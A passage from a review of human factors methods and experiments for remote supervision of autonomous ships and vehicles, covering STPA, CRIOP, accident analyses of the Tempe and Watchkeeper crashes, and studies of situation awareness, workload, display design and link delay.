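Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of Jens Rasmussen's research on Danish industrial plants, starts from what the system must achieve. Analysts use documents and experts' knowledge to draw a map with the system's purposes at the top, its functions in the middle and its equipment at the bottom. They then study the decisions people must make, the strategies available, who could do each part of the work and what skills that person would need. The output is mainly a list of what displays must show and how the work could be divided.

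For a ship whose camera pictures have stopped arriving, the analyst follows the lines on the map from the cameras up to the lookout function, then back down to whatever else supports it. Radar tracks need much less bandwidth than video and may still get through, so the station should let an operator switch to them easily. Finding such alternatives makes the method useful for failures that no procedure covers. But it takes a lot of work, and it is better at identifying what people could do than which mistakes they are likely to make.

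CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) is a structured review of a control centre that the Norwegian oil industry has used for decades. The current handbook, Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025), *CRIOP*, is for checking whether a centre can handle all modes of operation safely and efficiently. Operators, designers and human factors specialists meet with the drawings and procedures at hand. They go through checklists on topics such as layout, alarms and training, then talk through a few serious scenarios, discussing what the operator would notice, conclude and do at each event. They finish with a list of problems and the people responsible for fixing them.

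CRIOP is the most practical of these methods for an employer because the people who can change the design take part in the analysis. However, it depends on a good choice of scenarios, and a confident designer can talk an operator out of an objection.

### STPA, with a worked example

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. In Tempe, for instance, Uber's software suppressed braking because its engineers had designed it to. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares STPA with fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back through the failures that could cause it. STPA includes a broader set of scenarios, including unsafe interactions in which nothing fails.

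Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) contains detailed guidance on the four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to them. Turn each hazard round to get a safety constraint.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down from each controller and feedback coming back up.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
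4. Find scenarios that explain why someone might give the unsafe command, or why a safe one might not take effect.

"Operator is distracted" is a possible cause, so it belongs in the fourth step and should not be listed as a hazard in the first. The handbook also warns against assuming that commands are always carried out. An arrow from the operator to the ship means only that the operator can send a command, which may arrive late or never.

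Suppose an unmanned cargo ship is crossing a busy strait at 12 knots. Its navigation system cannot predict what some fishing boats ahead will do, so it alerts an operator in a remote operations centre (ROC). The satellite link is degrading, so the pictures arrive late and sometimes freeze.

The loss to prevent is death or injury in a collision. The hazard is that the ship comes within a set minimum distance of another vessel, and the constraint is that it must keep at least that distance. The master is at the top of the control structure, followed by the operator, the navigation system, and the engine and rudder. To act safely, the operator needs to know where the boats are, what the navigation system is doing, who has control and how old the information is. Feedback reaches the operator through the link, so a poor link can make the operator wrong about all of these.

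The command to analyse is "take manual control of steering and speed". *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table separates "too early" from "too late" because they have different remedies.

| Type | Unsafe control action | One possible cause | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator leaves the ship on a collision course although the link is good enough to steer by | A frozen picture looks live, so the boats seem further away | Display: show the age of every picture and grey out old ones |
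| Given wrongly | The operator takes control although the link is too poor to steer by | The procedure tells operators to take over whenever the ship asks | Procedure: set a link limit, beyond which the operator orders a fallback state |
| Too early | The operator takes control and turns before locating all the boats | The alarm makes a fast response feel like the right one | Training: practise confirming every boat's position before the first turn |
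| Too late | The operator takes control when the ship no longer has room to turn | The link has always recovered before, so the operator waits | Training: include simulator sessions in which the link keeps getting worse |
| Stopped too soon | The operator releases control halfway through the turn | The operator believes the navigation system has resumed, but it is still waiting | Display: keep the operator in control until the navigation system confirms that it has taken over |

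The requirements for "not given" and "given wrongly" conflict. Operators trained only to take over promptly will sometimes do so on a link that cannot support it, but they will hesitate if they are trained only to distrust the link. A published limit helps with both problems, provided the ship has a safe fallback state available in the strait. The ship must also be able to enter that state by itself, because the operator's order may not get through.

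"Too late" needs a figure. Suppose the boats are 1.5 nautical miles (2,780 metres) away, the ship is closing on them at 15 knots (7.7 metres per second), and it must start turning 800 metres before it reaches them:

time until the last safe turn = (2,780 − 800) ÷ 7.7 ≈ 257 seconds

If the picture is 10 seconds old, the command takes 5 seconds to arrive and the operator needs two minutes to understand the scene, about two minutes remain. In this invented case, the operator's thinking time matters much more than the delay. A display that showed the boats' tracks at once would probably save more time than a faster link, but a frozen picture could still mislead the operator.

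### What published analyses have found

*STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), a Korean study, covers a similar case, in which a ROC supervises a ship that has a system outside its design limits. The researchers used expert workshops, literature and accident records to identify ten hazards, 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. Only ten of the scenarios are categorised as human interaction, although remote operators also appear elsewhere in the control structure. The main risk factors were lost situation awareness, unequal information, delayed commands and poor coordination between systems.

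One unsafe action in the study is the ship failing to start its backup propulsion when the main engine fails. In two of the loss scenarios, the ship drifts into heavy traffic or towards shallow water. These scenarios describe consequences, but a designer needs causes, such as a sensor that still reports the main engine as running. The study leaves detailed countermeasures to future research, so its analysis had not yet changed a design.

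To look further into human causes, Zhang and colleagues combined STPA with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, poor supervision and organisational influences. With five experts, they identified 27 unsafe control actions and 42 causal factors for a remotely controlled ship with a small crew. In their example, an operator orders a collision-avoidance manoeuvre too late because of information overload and a cluttered screen. They trace this to inadequate simulator training, and then to a company that prioritises output over the centre's design and fatigue management.

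That chain is plausible, but no accident evidence supports it over other plausible chains. The operator in the study also receives commands from the ROC, so the results apply only partly to an operator who works in the ROC. Zhang and colleagues recommend better technology and training but do not report a redesigned station.

Earlier STPA work was somewhat closer to actual designs. Solberg proposed changes to the ReVolt prototype ship in 2018, according to the Korean study's review. Rokseth and others checked their safety strategies partly in a simulator, according to Zhang and colleagues' review.

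For cars, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study, used STPA on an automated vehicle that a person could also control remotely. It called remote operation an important source of hazards but concentrated on conditions around the vehicle and did not examine human control errors. That scope was reasonable, but someone designing a remote driver's station would also need an analysis of those errors.

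Park, Johnsen and colleagues applied CRIOP to a planned ROC for MF Estelle, an autonomous passenger ferry that began operating in Stockholm in 2023. The ROC is meant to let fewer people supervise several vessels. It was the first use of CRIOP on a ROC for autonomous ships. They did the analysis while several concepts were still undecided, when changes are least expensive.

*Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a workshop that used an adapted version of CRIOP's scenario analysis to examine a prototype screen for another ferry. The workshop concentrated on switching from autonomous to manual control in critical situations. Hoem (2022) argues in *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships* that involving operators this early also helps to decide which functions they should handle and which the ship should.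 Still, no published study seems to have followed a ROC through such an analysis and the resulting design change and found fewer errors.

### Eight analyses of the Tempe crash

Researchers also use formal methods after accidents. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight of them to the Tempe crash to find a method for a possible British road accident investigation branch. They chose AcciMap.

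An AcciMap is a diagram of the decisions and events behind an accident, arranged in levels from the road up to government and international bodies. Arrows show how one influenced another. The researchers identified 19 actors, including regulators and city planners, and then mapped 39 decisions, actions and events. They derived 21 possible recommendations from these, including putting two testers in each car who regularly swap tasks, giving both of them controls, analysing the driver's workload, and keeping phones in the glovebox.

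AcciMap and the accident version of STPA both covered every level of the system. AcciMap also met six of Rasmussen's seven principles of how accidents happen, more than any other method. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that this result is a little circular, because Rasmussen also devised AcciMap. The principle it missed was gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice. This matters for the Tempe crash, because Uber's safeguards had weakened over time as the company went from two people per car to one.

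The analysis contains an error because it relied on a short preliminary report and news coverage. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the car had identified the pedestrian and activated emergency braking, which Uber had disabled. The NTSB later established that the software never classified her as a pedestrian and delayed its own braking for a second. Wrong facts remain wrong in a thorough diagram and can look more certain there.

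Some of the recommendations in the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) match changes that Uber had made by December 2018, such as putting two people in every car. The report came out three months later, so its analysis did not predict those changes.

### What a drone crash can teach ship operators

ROCs for ships have had few accidents to study, so Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed the crash of a British military Watchkeeper drone at West Wales Airport in June 2018. The drone touched down in a crosswind, but its automatic landing system failed to detect the ground and aborted the landing. The crew in the ground station saw the drone veer onto the grass on video and believed it had landed there. Four seconds after the automatic abort, a pilot ordered a manual abort, and two seconds later he cut the engine. By then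 the drone was 40 feet up, and it came down in a tree.

The researchers used the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. In it, information from the world triggers a mental template formed by past experience. The template guides what a person does, and the action produces new information. The researchers sorted the contents of the official accident report into information, templates and actions, and discussed them with four experts. They then drew one model of what happened and another of what should have happened.

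The main difference was where the pilots were looking. A status display showed that the landing had been aborted, but the alert was small and silent. The crew were watching video from a reconnaissance camera, which faced backwards during landings and gave only a partial view. Everything they knew was consistent with a landing, since air traffic control had reported a touchdown and drones had drifted off the centreline at that airport before.

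Lynch and colleagues concluded that centres that supervise ships need more noticeable alerts, careful rules for using video, and training for unexpected situations. The analysis is persuasive because it explains why trained people did something that looks absurd in hindsight. But it covers only one accident, and the researchers knew the outcome when they modelled what should have happened. They also acknowledge that the crew had seconds to decide, whereas a ship's operator often has minutes.

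The lesson about video probably transfers better than the one about timing. Lynch and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Osga and McWilliams of an interface for uncrewed vessels, which found a high risk that distracted operators would mistake the system's mode. A rear camera view could also distract them. Lynch and colleagues also cite a review of 68 American military drone accidents in which unsafe acts made up 38 percent of the causal factors. Errors of judgement or decision accounted for 53 percent of those acts, or about a fifth of all the causal factors, so better decision support would not address most of them.

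### Do analysts agree, and are they right?

Stanton and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether most of the methods they compared lead different analysts to the same result, or to a correct one. They were particularly concerned about AcciMap, which has no built-in list of causes for analysts to choose from. HFACS does have such a list, but when Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version of it in air traffic control, they found that people classified the same incidents too differently for it to be reliable.

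SHERPA has better evidence behind it, at least for simple equipment. Chris Baber and Neville Stanton (1996) used it to predict the errors people would make with a London Underground ticket machine, then watched passengers use the machine. The predictions matched the observed errors fairly well. This is encouraging for similar equipment, such as a remote assistant's answer screen, but supervising a ship in a crowded strait is too different a task for the result to apply.

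STPA's supporters make larger claims. The Korean study repeats a claim by Leveson, who invented the method, that STPA finds every scenario older methods find, and more, with less effort. Thomas is more modest in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025), which proposes a formal structure for scenarios because new analysts can get stuck and reviewers need a way to find gaps. The Korean researchers also accept that unforeseen events may fall outside the analysis. An analyst whose diagram showed one robotaxi and one assistant would probably have missed the San Francisco backlog, which took hundreds of cars to create.

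Human reliability analysis is the most thoroughly tested of these methods. Barry Kirwan and colleagues (1997) had 30 British assessors estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true error rates the researchers knew. They found that 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value and 38 percent were within a factor of three. If an assessor estimates one error in 100, the true rate could therefore easily be one in ten or one in 1,000. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2016) compared analysts' predictions with real crews' performance in a plant simulator and found that analysts using the same method often differed considerably.

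Part of the reason is how much judgement the calculation contains. In HEART, a quicker British method, the analyst multiplies a base probability by a factor for each bad condition, after judging how strongly the condition applies on a scale from 0 to 1. For a procedure with some checking, the base is 0.003, and a shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11:

strength 0.4: 0.003 × (10 × 0.4 + 1) = 0.015

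strength 0.8: 0.003 × (10 × 0.8 + 1) = 0.027

Two reasonable analysts could easily choose these two strengths for the same link failure, and one would predict almost twice as many errors.

Nuclear error probabilities may apply fairly well to checklist work, which is similar in any control room. They are much less suitable for estimating how often people notice a fault that starts without an alarm. THERP's standard estimate is that a control-room team fails to diagnose a problem within 20 minutes of an alarm about once in 100 events. In the Newcastle experiment, most of the seafarers missed a compass fault that began without an alarm. Until ROCs and remote-driving companies have their own error rates, they should use the nuclear probabilities to compare designs, not to prove that a design is safe enough.

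Companies could test the other methods fairly cheaply. Vay, for example, already has video of its remote drivers' errors. Several teams could analyse the same driving station without seeing the video and list the errors they expect. Comparing the lists would show how far the teams agree, and checking them against the video would show what they missed. A good test would be whether any team predicted that novices would brake too late for lights they had already seen.

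## How are supervision designs tested with operators?

Watching people use a supervision station can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for in an analysis on paper, and can show which of two displays works better. In a typical experiment, a few dozen people supervise or drive a simulated vehicle while researchers vary one or two features, such as the screen layout or the communication delay. The conclusions depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

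### Measuring situation awareness

The best-known test is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes the procedure. Researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening just before the freeze, then compare the answers with the true situation. A remote ship operator might have to say where the nearest vessel is, which ship has to give way and how close the two will pass. These questions match Endsley's three steps of perceiving, understanding and projecting.

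*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes an experiment that paused each run five times and used one question for each step. Suppose a ship operator in a similar test answers four of the five perception questions correctly, three of the five on understanding and two of the five on projection:

(4 + 3 + 2) ÷ 15 = 60%

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it suggests the display shows where the ships are but not where they are going. One person's score is also imprecise. With only 15 questions, someone whose true level is 60 percent could easily score from 40 to 80 percent, so researchers have to average over many people or many freezes.

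The main objection to SAGAT is that it interrupts the task. Endsley replied in "Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems" (1995) that the pauses had no measurable effect on how well fighter pilots then performed in a simulator. A harder problem is that traffic on a public road can't be paused. In "Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars" (2021), Linkov and Vanžura therefore recommend questioning drivers on closed circuits and using eye tracking or observers' ratings in real traffic. They also suggest asking remote drivers about things a driver in the car would feel, such as the slope of the road.

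Fixed questions can hint at what matters. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this by showing ten people eight driving videos and asking them, when each one stopped, to describe what was happening and what could happen next. This shows what people notice without prompting, but descriptions are harder to score than answers to fixed questions.

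The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is quicker. After the task, operators rate ten items in three groups: how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The score is understanding plus supply minus demand. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used ten-point scales. For people who monitored a simulated car on screens, the average ratings were 4.99 on the three understanding items, 4.50 on the four supply items and 3.90 on the three demand items:

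3 × 4.99 + 4 × 4.50 − 3 × 3.90 ≈ 21.3

SART does not interrupt operators, but they cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who is confident and has not noticed that the picture is frozen could score well on SART and badly on SAGAT. Wang and colleagues cite a 1998 comparison in which SAGAT measured what people accurately knew, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. Researchers can look for these disagreements by using both measures, as *FleetScape* (2026) did with pilots supervising up to 15 simulated drones.

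### Measuring workload, attention and performance

Most of these studies measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs and picks the aspect in each that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks an aspect is its weight. An invented remote driver might produce these figures:

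| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance (a high rating means poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | 15 | 850 |

The score is 850 ÷ 15, or about 57. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 43 for the same answers. Some also use scales of nine, ten or 20 points, so scores from different studies are often not comparable.

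A single rating can also hide a short peak in workload. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025), which adapts the questionnaire to automated vehicles, collected one set of ratings from each of 25 students after a 15-minute session that included a sunny motorway drive and a foggy night drive.

Physiological measures can track such changes as they happen. The heart tends to beat faster and more evenly during mental effort. People sweat more when they are tense or excited, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. But a warm room or a cup of coffee can have similar effects, so a change in the signal does not show what caused it.

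Eye tracking records where an operator looks and for how long, but Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment demonstrated that it cannot show whether the operator understood what was there.

The most direct measures are response times and errors, such as missed requests or collisions. Collisions are rare even in simulators, so many studies count hard braking and sharp steering instead. These are reasonable substitutes because they are associated with crashes in ordinary driving, but a remote driver may also brake hard because they can't feel the vehicle slowing down.

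### Where the tests take place

| Setting | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulator | Which of several screens or delays works better, including in situations that end in a crash | The effects of real danger, a moving vehicle or a busy control room |
| Full simulator | How a whole station or crew copes with alarms, handovers and failures | How people behave after months of routine |
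| Staged automation | How people respond to automation that does not exist yet | How often and in what ways real software fails |
| Field trial | Whether a design works with real vehicles, light and radio links | How people handle emergencies too dangerous to stage |

The Shore Control Lab in Norway is a full simulator. Erik Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), describes it as a full-scale prototype of a control centre for autonomous ships.

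In staged automation, a hidden person plays the part of the software. "The RRADS Platform" (2015), by Sonia Baltodano and colleagues, describes a car with a partition that hides the driver from the participant in the passenger seat. In a test of a remote assistance centre, a colleague in the next room could send requests as if they came from a robotaxi. The method is cheap, but the hidden person has to imitate the mistakes that real software would make.

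Researchers can also check whether results from a simulator hold for a real vehicle. In *Mapping Grip Force Characteristics in the Measurement of Stress in Driving*, 39 students used the same station to drive a real Kia remotely and a virtual car, while researchers measured stress by how hard the students gripped the wheel. The seat, screens and pedals were the same for both cars, so this equipment could not account for any difference between the two.

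### Displays for remote drivers and assistants

Remote drivers usually work from camera pictures, which make distances hard to judge. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) tested whether a bird's-eye view built from a laser scanner (lidar) would help. Eighteen people, mostly students with little or no experience of remote driving, drove a real car-sized vehicle round a 40-metre obstacle course. They parked between cones, made a tight turn, steered through a chicane and stopped at a line. Each person drove one lap with cameras only, one with the lidar view only and one with a front camera and a lidar view side by side.

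| Average result | Cameras | Lidar view | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 149 seconds | 168 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 65 | 51 | 78 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 43 | 48 | 35 |

People rated the combined display as significantly more usable than either alternative. Its advantages in lap time and workload were statistically significant only against the lidar view, which few companies would use alone. Collision counts did not differ significantly, and the camera view had slightly fewer collisions than the combined display. The collision data therefore do not support the paper's claim that the combined display "maximizes safety margins".

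Kuczma and colleagues also removed about 7 percent of the data as outliers so that extreme manoeuvres would not distort the averages. This is common when comparing typical performance, but a safety assessor would want to look at the extreme manoeuvres first. The drivers sat in the same car park as the vehicle, and the video link added at most 25 milliseconds of delay, so the test does not show how the display would work over a mobile network.

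Even so, the result complicates an earlier finding. Kuczma and colleagues cite an online study of 150 people in which a bird's-eye view sometimes made important features harder to notice. Both findings could be right, because the people in the online study were watching rather than driving. A driver steering between closely spaced cones needs to judge distances, while a supervisor watching a street needs to recognise a pedestrian. A company could offer the bird's-eye view for slow manoeuvres and keep the camera picture for traffic.

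Camera height also affects remote driving. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle*, Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham (2024) had 148 students drive a simulated town route once with the camera at a driver's eye level and once with it on the roof. With the roof camera, the students were 14 percent faster and reported less frustration and mental demand. The results don't show which camera is safer, even though the sample is far larger than most in the field. There were 20 collisions with the roof camera and 19 with the eye-level camera, but the published estimate is so uncertain that the odds of a collision with the roof camera could be anywhere from about a third to four times those with the eye-level camera.

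For remote assistance, the closest test is in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025). It compared three ways of using a mouse to guide automated cars through roadworks: choosing one of the paths the car suggested, clicking a series of points for it to follow, or drawing the path by hand. The 23 participants, whose average age was 24, had no experience of remote control. They handled between one and four cars at a time and had two minutes to get them all through.

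Choosing a suggested path worked best on almost every measure. The cars strayed about a quarter less from the middle of the lane than with clicking or drawing. Average workload on a 20-point scale was 6.1 for choosing, 8.0 for clicking and 9.7 for drawing. People who drew paths missed the most requests, especially with four cars. Participants also liked suggested paths most. The paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with them, but low numbers on that scale mean high satisfaction.

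This result supports designs like Motional's, in which the car proposes a plan for the assistant to approve. However, the experiment measured how well people guide a car, not whether they would reject a plausible but dangerous suggestion. Choosing takes so little effort that people might approve a bad path without examining it. A follow-up could include some bad suggestions and count how many people accept them.

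Eye tracking also showed that participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, so an assistant working on one car might not notice that a more urgent request had arrived. One participant asked for the display to switch to the most urgent case automatically, after a short warning. That could help, but a sudden switch while the assistant is drawing a path could cause a mistake.

### Alerts that people can feel

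Supervisors already have a lot to look at, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a vibrating vest could warn them of danger. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles closed in. The position of the vibration on the vest showed the direction of each approaching vehicle. Participants worked with the screens alone, with the vest while the screens were off, and with both.

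| Average result | Screens | Vest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SART score, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| SART score, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| NASA-TLX workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| NASA-TLX workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Across the car and the drone, people rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and workload did not differ significantly. They found the drone harder to monitor, probably in part because danger could also come from above or below.

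The results for the vest alone need some caution because they are self-ratings. People who could see nothing rated their own awareness higher than people watching four camera views rated theirs. They may have located the hazards better, since the vest signaled the direction, or they may just have felt less overwhelmed. After every trial, they also reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. Those reports could have shown whether they located the hazards better, but the published results cover only the ratings.

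In every trial, a sound also announced the danger about ten seconds after the start, and people could take as long as they liked to respond. The experiment therefore shows that a vest can make a known danger feel easier to follow. It did not test whether vibrations would alert someone who has stopped paying attention, which is when a supervisor would need them most.

### How much delay can a remote driver manage?

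In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) compared a delay of 150 milliseconds, which is typical of mobile networks, with one of 50. Twenty-nine students drove a simulated town route with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. At 150 milliseconds they steered and braked slightly more sharply, but neither performance nor workload was significantly worse. The study also tested a predictive display, which draws the car where it should be by now instead of where the delayed picture shows it. The display did not help, but it had little chance to because the longer delay did so little harm.

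Predictive displays help with longer delays. Musicant and colleagues describe an experiment by Brudnak in which a delay of 500 milliseconds cut drivers' speed by 30 percent and more than doubled their deviation from the path. Adding a predictive display raised speed by 29 percent and reduced the deviation by 35 percent compared with the delay alone.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, tested how long a delay must be before it affects an operator. Ten people steered a simulated robot with a joystick at six delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain signals associated with workload changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that people were working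 harder before their driving got worse.

Both thresholds are inexact because a bigger sample can detect a smaller change. The same experiment with 100 people might have placed them lower. The maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds that Chen and colleagues suggest is also hard to accept. They chose it because speed and brain signals stopped changing significantly beyond that point, but people were already driving less accurately at that delay.

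Studies disagree about the effect of delays near 150 milliseconds. An earlier simulator study that Musicant and colleagues cite found that sharp steering on a road between towns was more common with a delay of 150 milliseconds than with 50, and more common still with 250. Speed may explain part of the disagreement, because a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds at 50 km/h and twice as far at 100 km/h. A company should therefore test its delay at the highest speed it intends to allow.

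Most of these experiments also used a constant delay, but the delay on real networks varies. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which people coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. A driver can learn to brake a fixed distance early, but not if the delay keeps changing. Experiments with a constant delay therefore probably overestimate how well operators would perform on a real network. Researchers could correct this by recording the delays on a real network and replaying them in the simulator.

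### Veitch's experiment on ships

Veitch and colleagues examined five influences on supervisors of autonomous vessels in one simulator experiment with 32 people. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take over without being asked.

| Factor | What the researchers compared | Result |
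|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers and navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better |
| Time spent monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Boredom changed, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to respond | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or unavailable | Worse without it |

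In this factorial design, the researchers vary all the factors at once in different combinations. Each participant contributes to all five comparisons, so the experiment needs far fewer people than five separate ones would. But the five factors have 32 combinations, and there were only 32 participants. The experiment can show that three vessels are harder to supervise than one on average, but it would be weak evidence on whether decision support helps more with three vessels.

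The results on time and decision support are the most useful to designers, who can change both. An alert that comes 40 seconds earlier gives an operator 60 seconds instead of 20, the two times tested in the experiment. The results also suggest testing decision support where time is shortest, since a tool that takes ten seconds to read would use up half of a 20-second window.

The gamers' performance is some evidence that remote operators don't need experience at sea to handle a short intervention. However, if the groups were equal in size, each had only 16 people, enough to reliably detect only a difference about as large as the normal spread between individuals. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for navigators. It also tested two interventions, not a whole job that includes weather, cargo and a crew.

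The experiment probably understates how often a bored operator would miss a problem that arrives without an alarm. Thirty minutes is short for a watch, and too short to show much of the vigilance decline that Mackworth found. Everyone also faced the takeover second, when they had just dealt with one emergency and had good reason to expect another. Because the order was the same for everyone, it does not bias comparisons such as the one between one vessel and three.

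*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, an older and much smaller study, used a more elaborate setup. Six people supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships on a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. The results suggest that human factors problems can persist even when every technical component is reliable. With only six participants, the study could identify some of these problems but not measure how common they are.

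Most of this research concerns navigation, but operators also have to notice machinery faults, such as a failing pump. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) tests two systems that support people monitoring an engine room from shore.

### Do the results apply to real supervisors?

Most of these experiments have between ten and 32 participants. Each person usually tries every design, which removes much of the variation between people. Colley and colleagues calculated beforehand that 21 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Small samples are therefore reasonable for measures such as workload or lap time, but not for rare errors. If all 18 people in a test handle a failure correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 15 percent.

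Many participants are also students in their twenties. Vay's remote drivers kept improving for about 20 hours of driving, while Kuczma's participants finished in 45 minutes and Colley's in 80. Students can still show which of two displays is easier to learn, and new employees start as beginners too. But the ranking may change with practice, because a crowded display that confuses a beginner may suit an expert who knows where to look. Professionals sometimes take part. *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* describes a German test in which 13 people from public transport control centres tried a remote-operation display and gave positive feedback. Employers could make this more common by lending trained staff to researchers.

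No laboratory can reproduce months in which almost nothing happens. Participants know that the researchers have planned something, and most sessions include several events. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. A laboratory test that presents a failure every ten minutes could therefore greatly overestimate how many failures a supervisor would catch at work.

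Airports have partly solved the problem of testing people on rare events. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that it was a test. This measures performance over months of ordinary shifts, and hidden test requests in a remote assistant's queue would do the same. Supervisors who saw a failure every day would no longer find failures rare, so frequent tests would also change the performance they measure. That may be a good reason to keep the tests running after the experiment ends.

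Self-ratings are the weakest evidence in this research when used on their own. For example, drivers in Kuczma's study preferred a display that did not significantly reduce collisions. Objective questions can also fail if they do not cover what has gone wrong, as in the Newcastle compass experiment.

Defenders of workload ratings reasonably reply that ratings and performance measure different things. People may make the same number of errors with two displays in a 20-minute test, even though one display leaves them exhausted. The tiring display may well lead to more errors in the eleventh hour of a shift, but researchers would have to test people that late in a shift to confirm it. Until they do, a lower workload score is a reason to prefer one of two displays that perform equally well, but it doesn't show that the display is safer.
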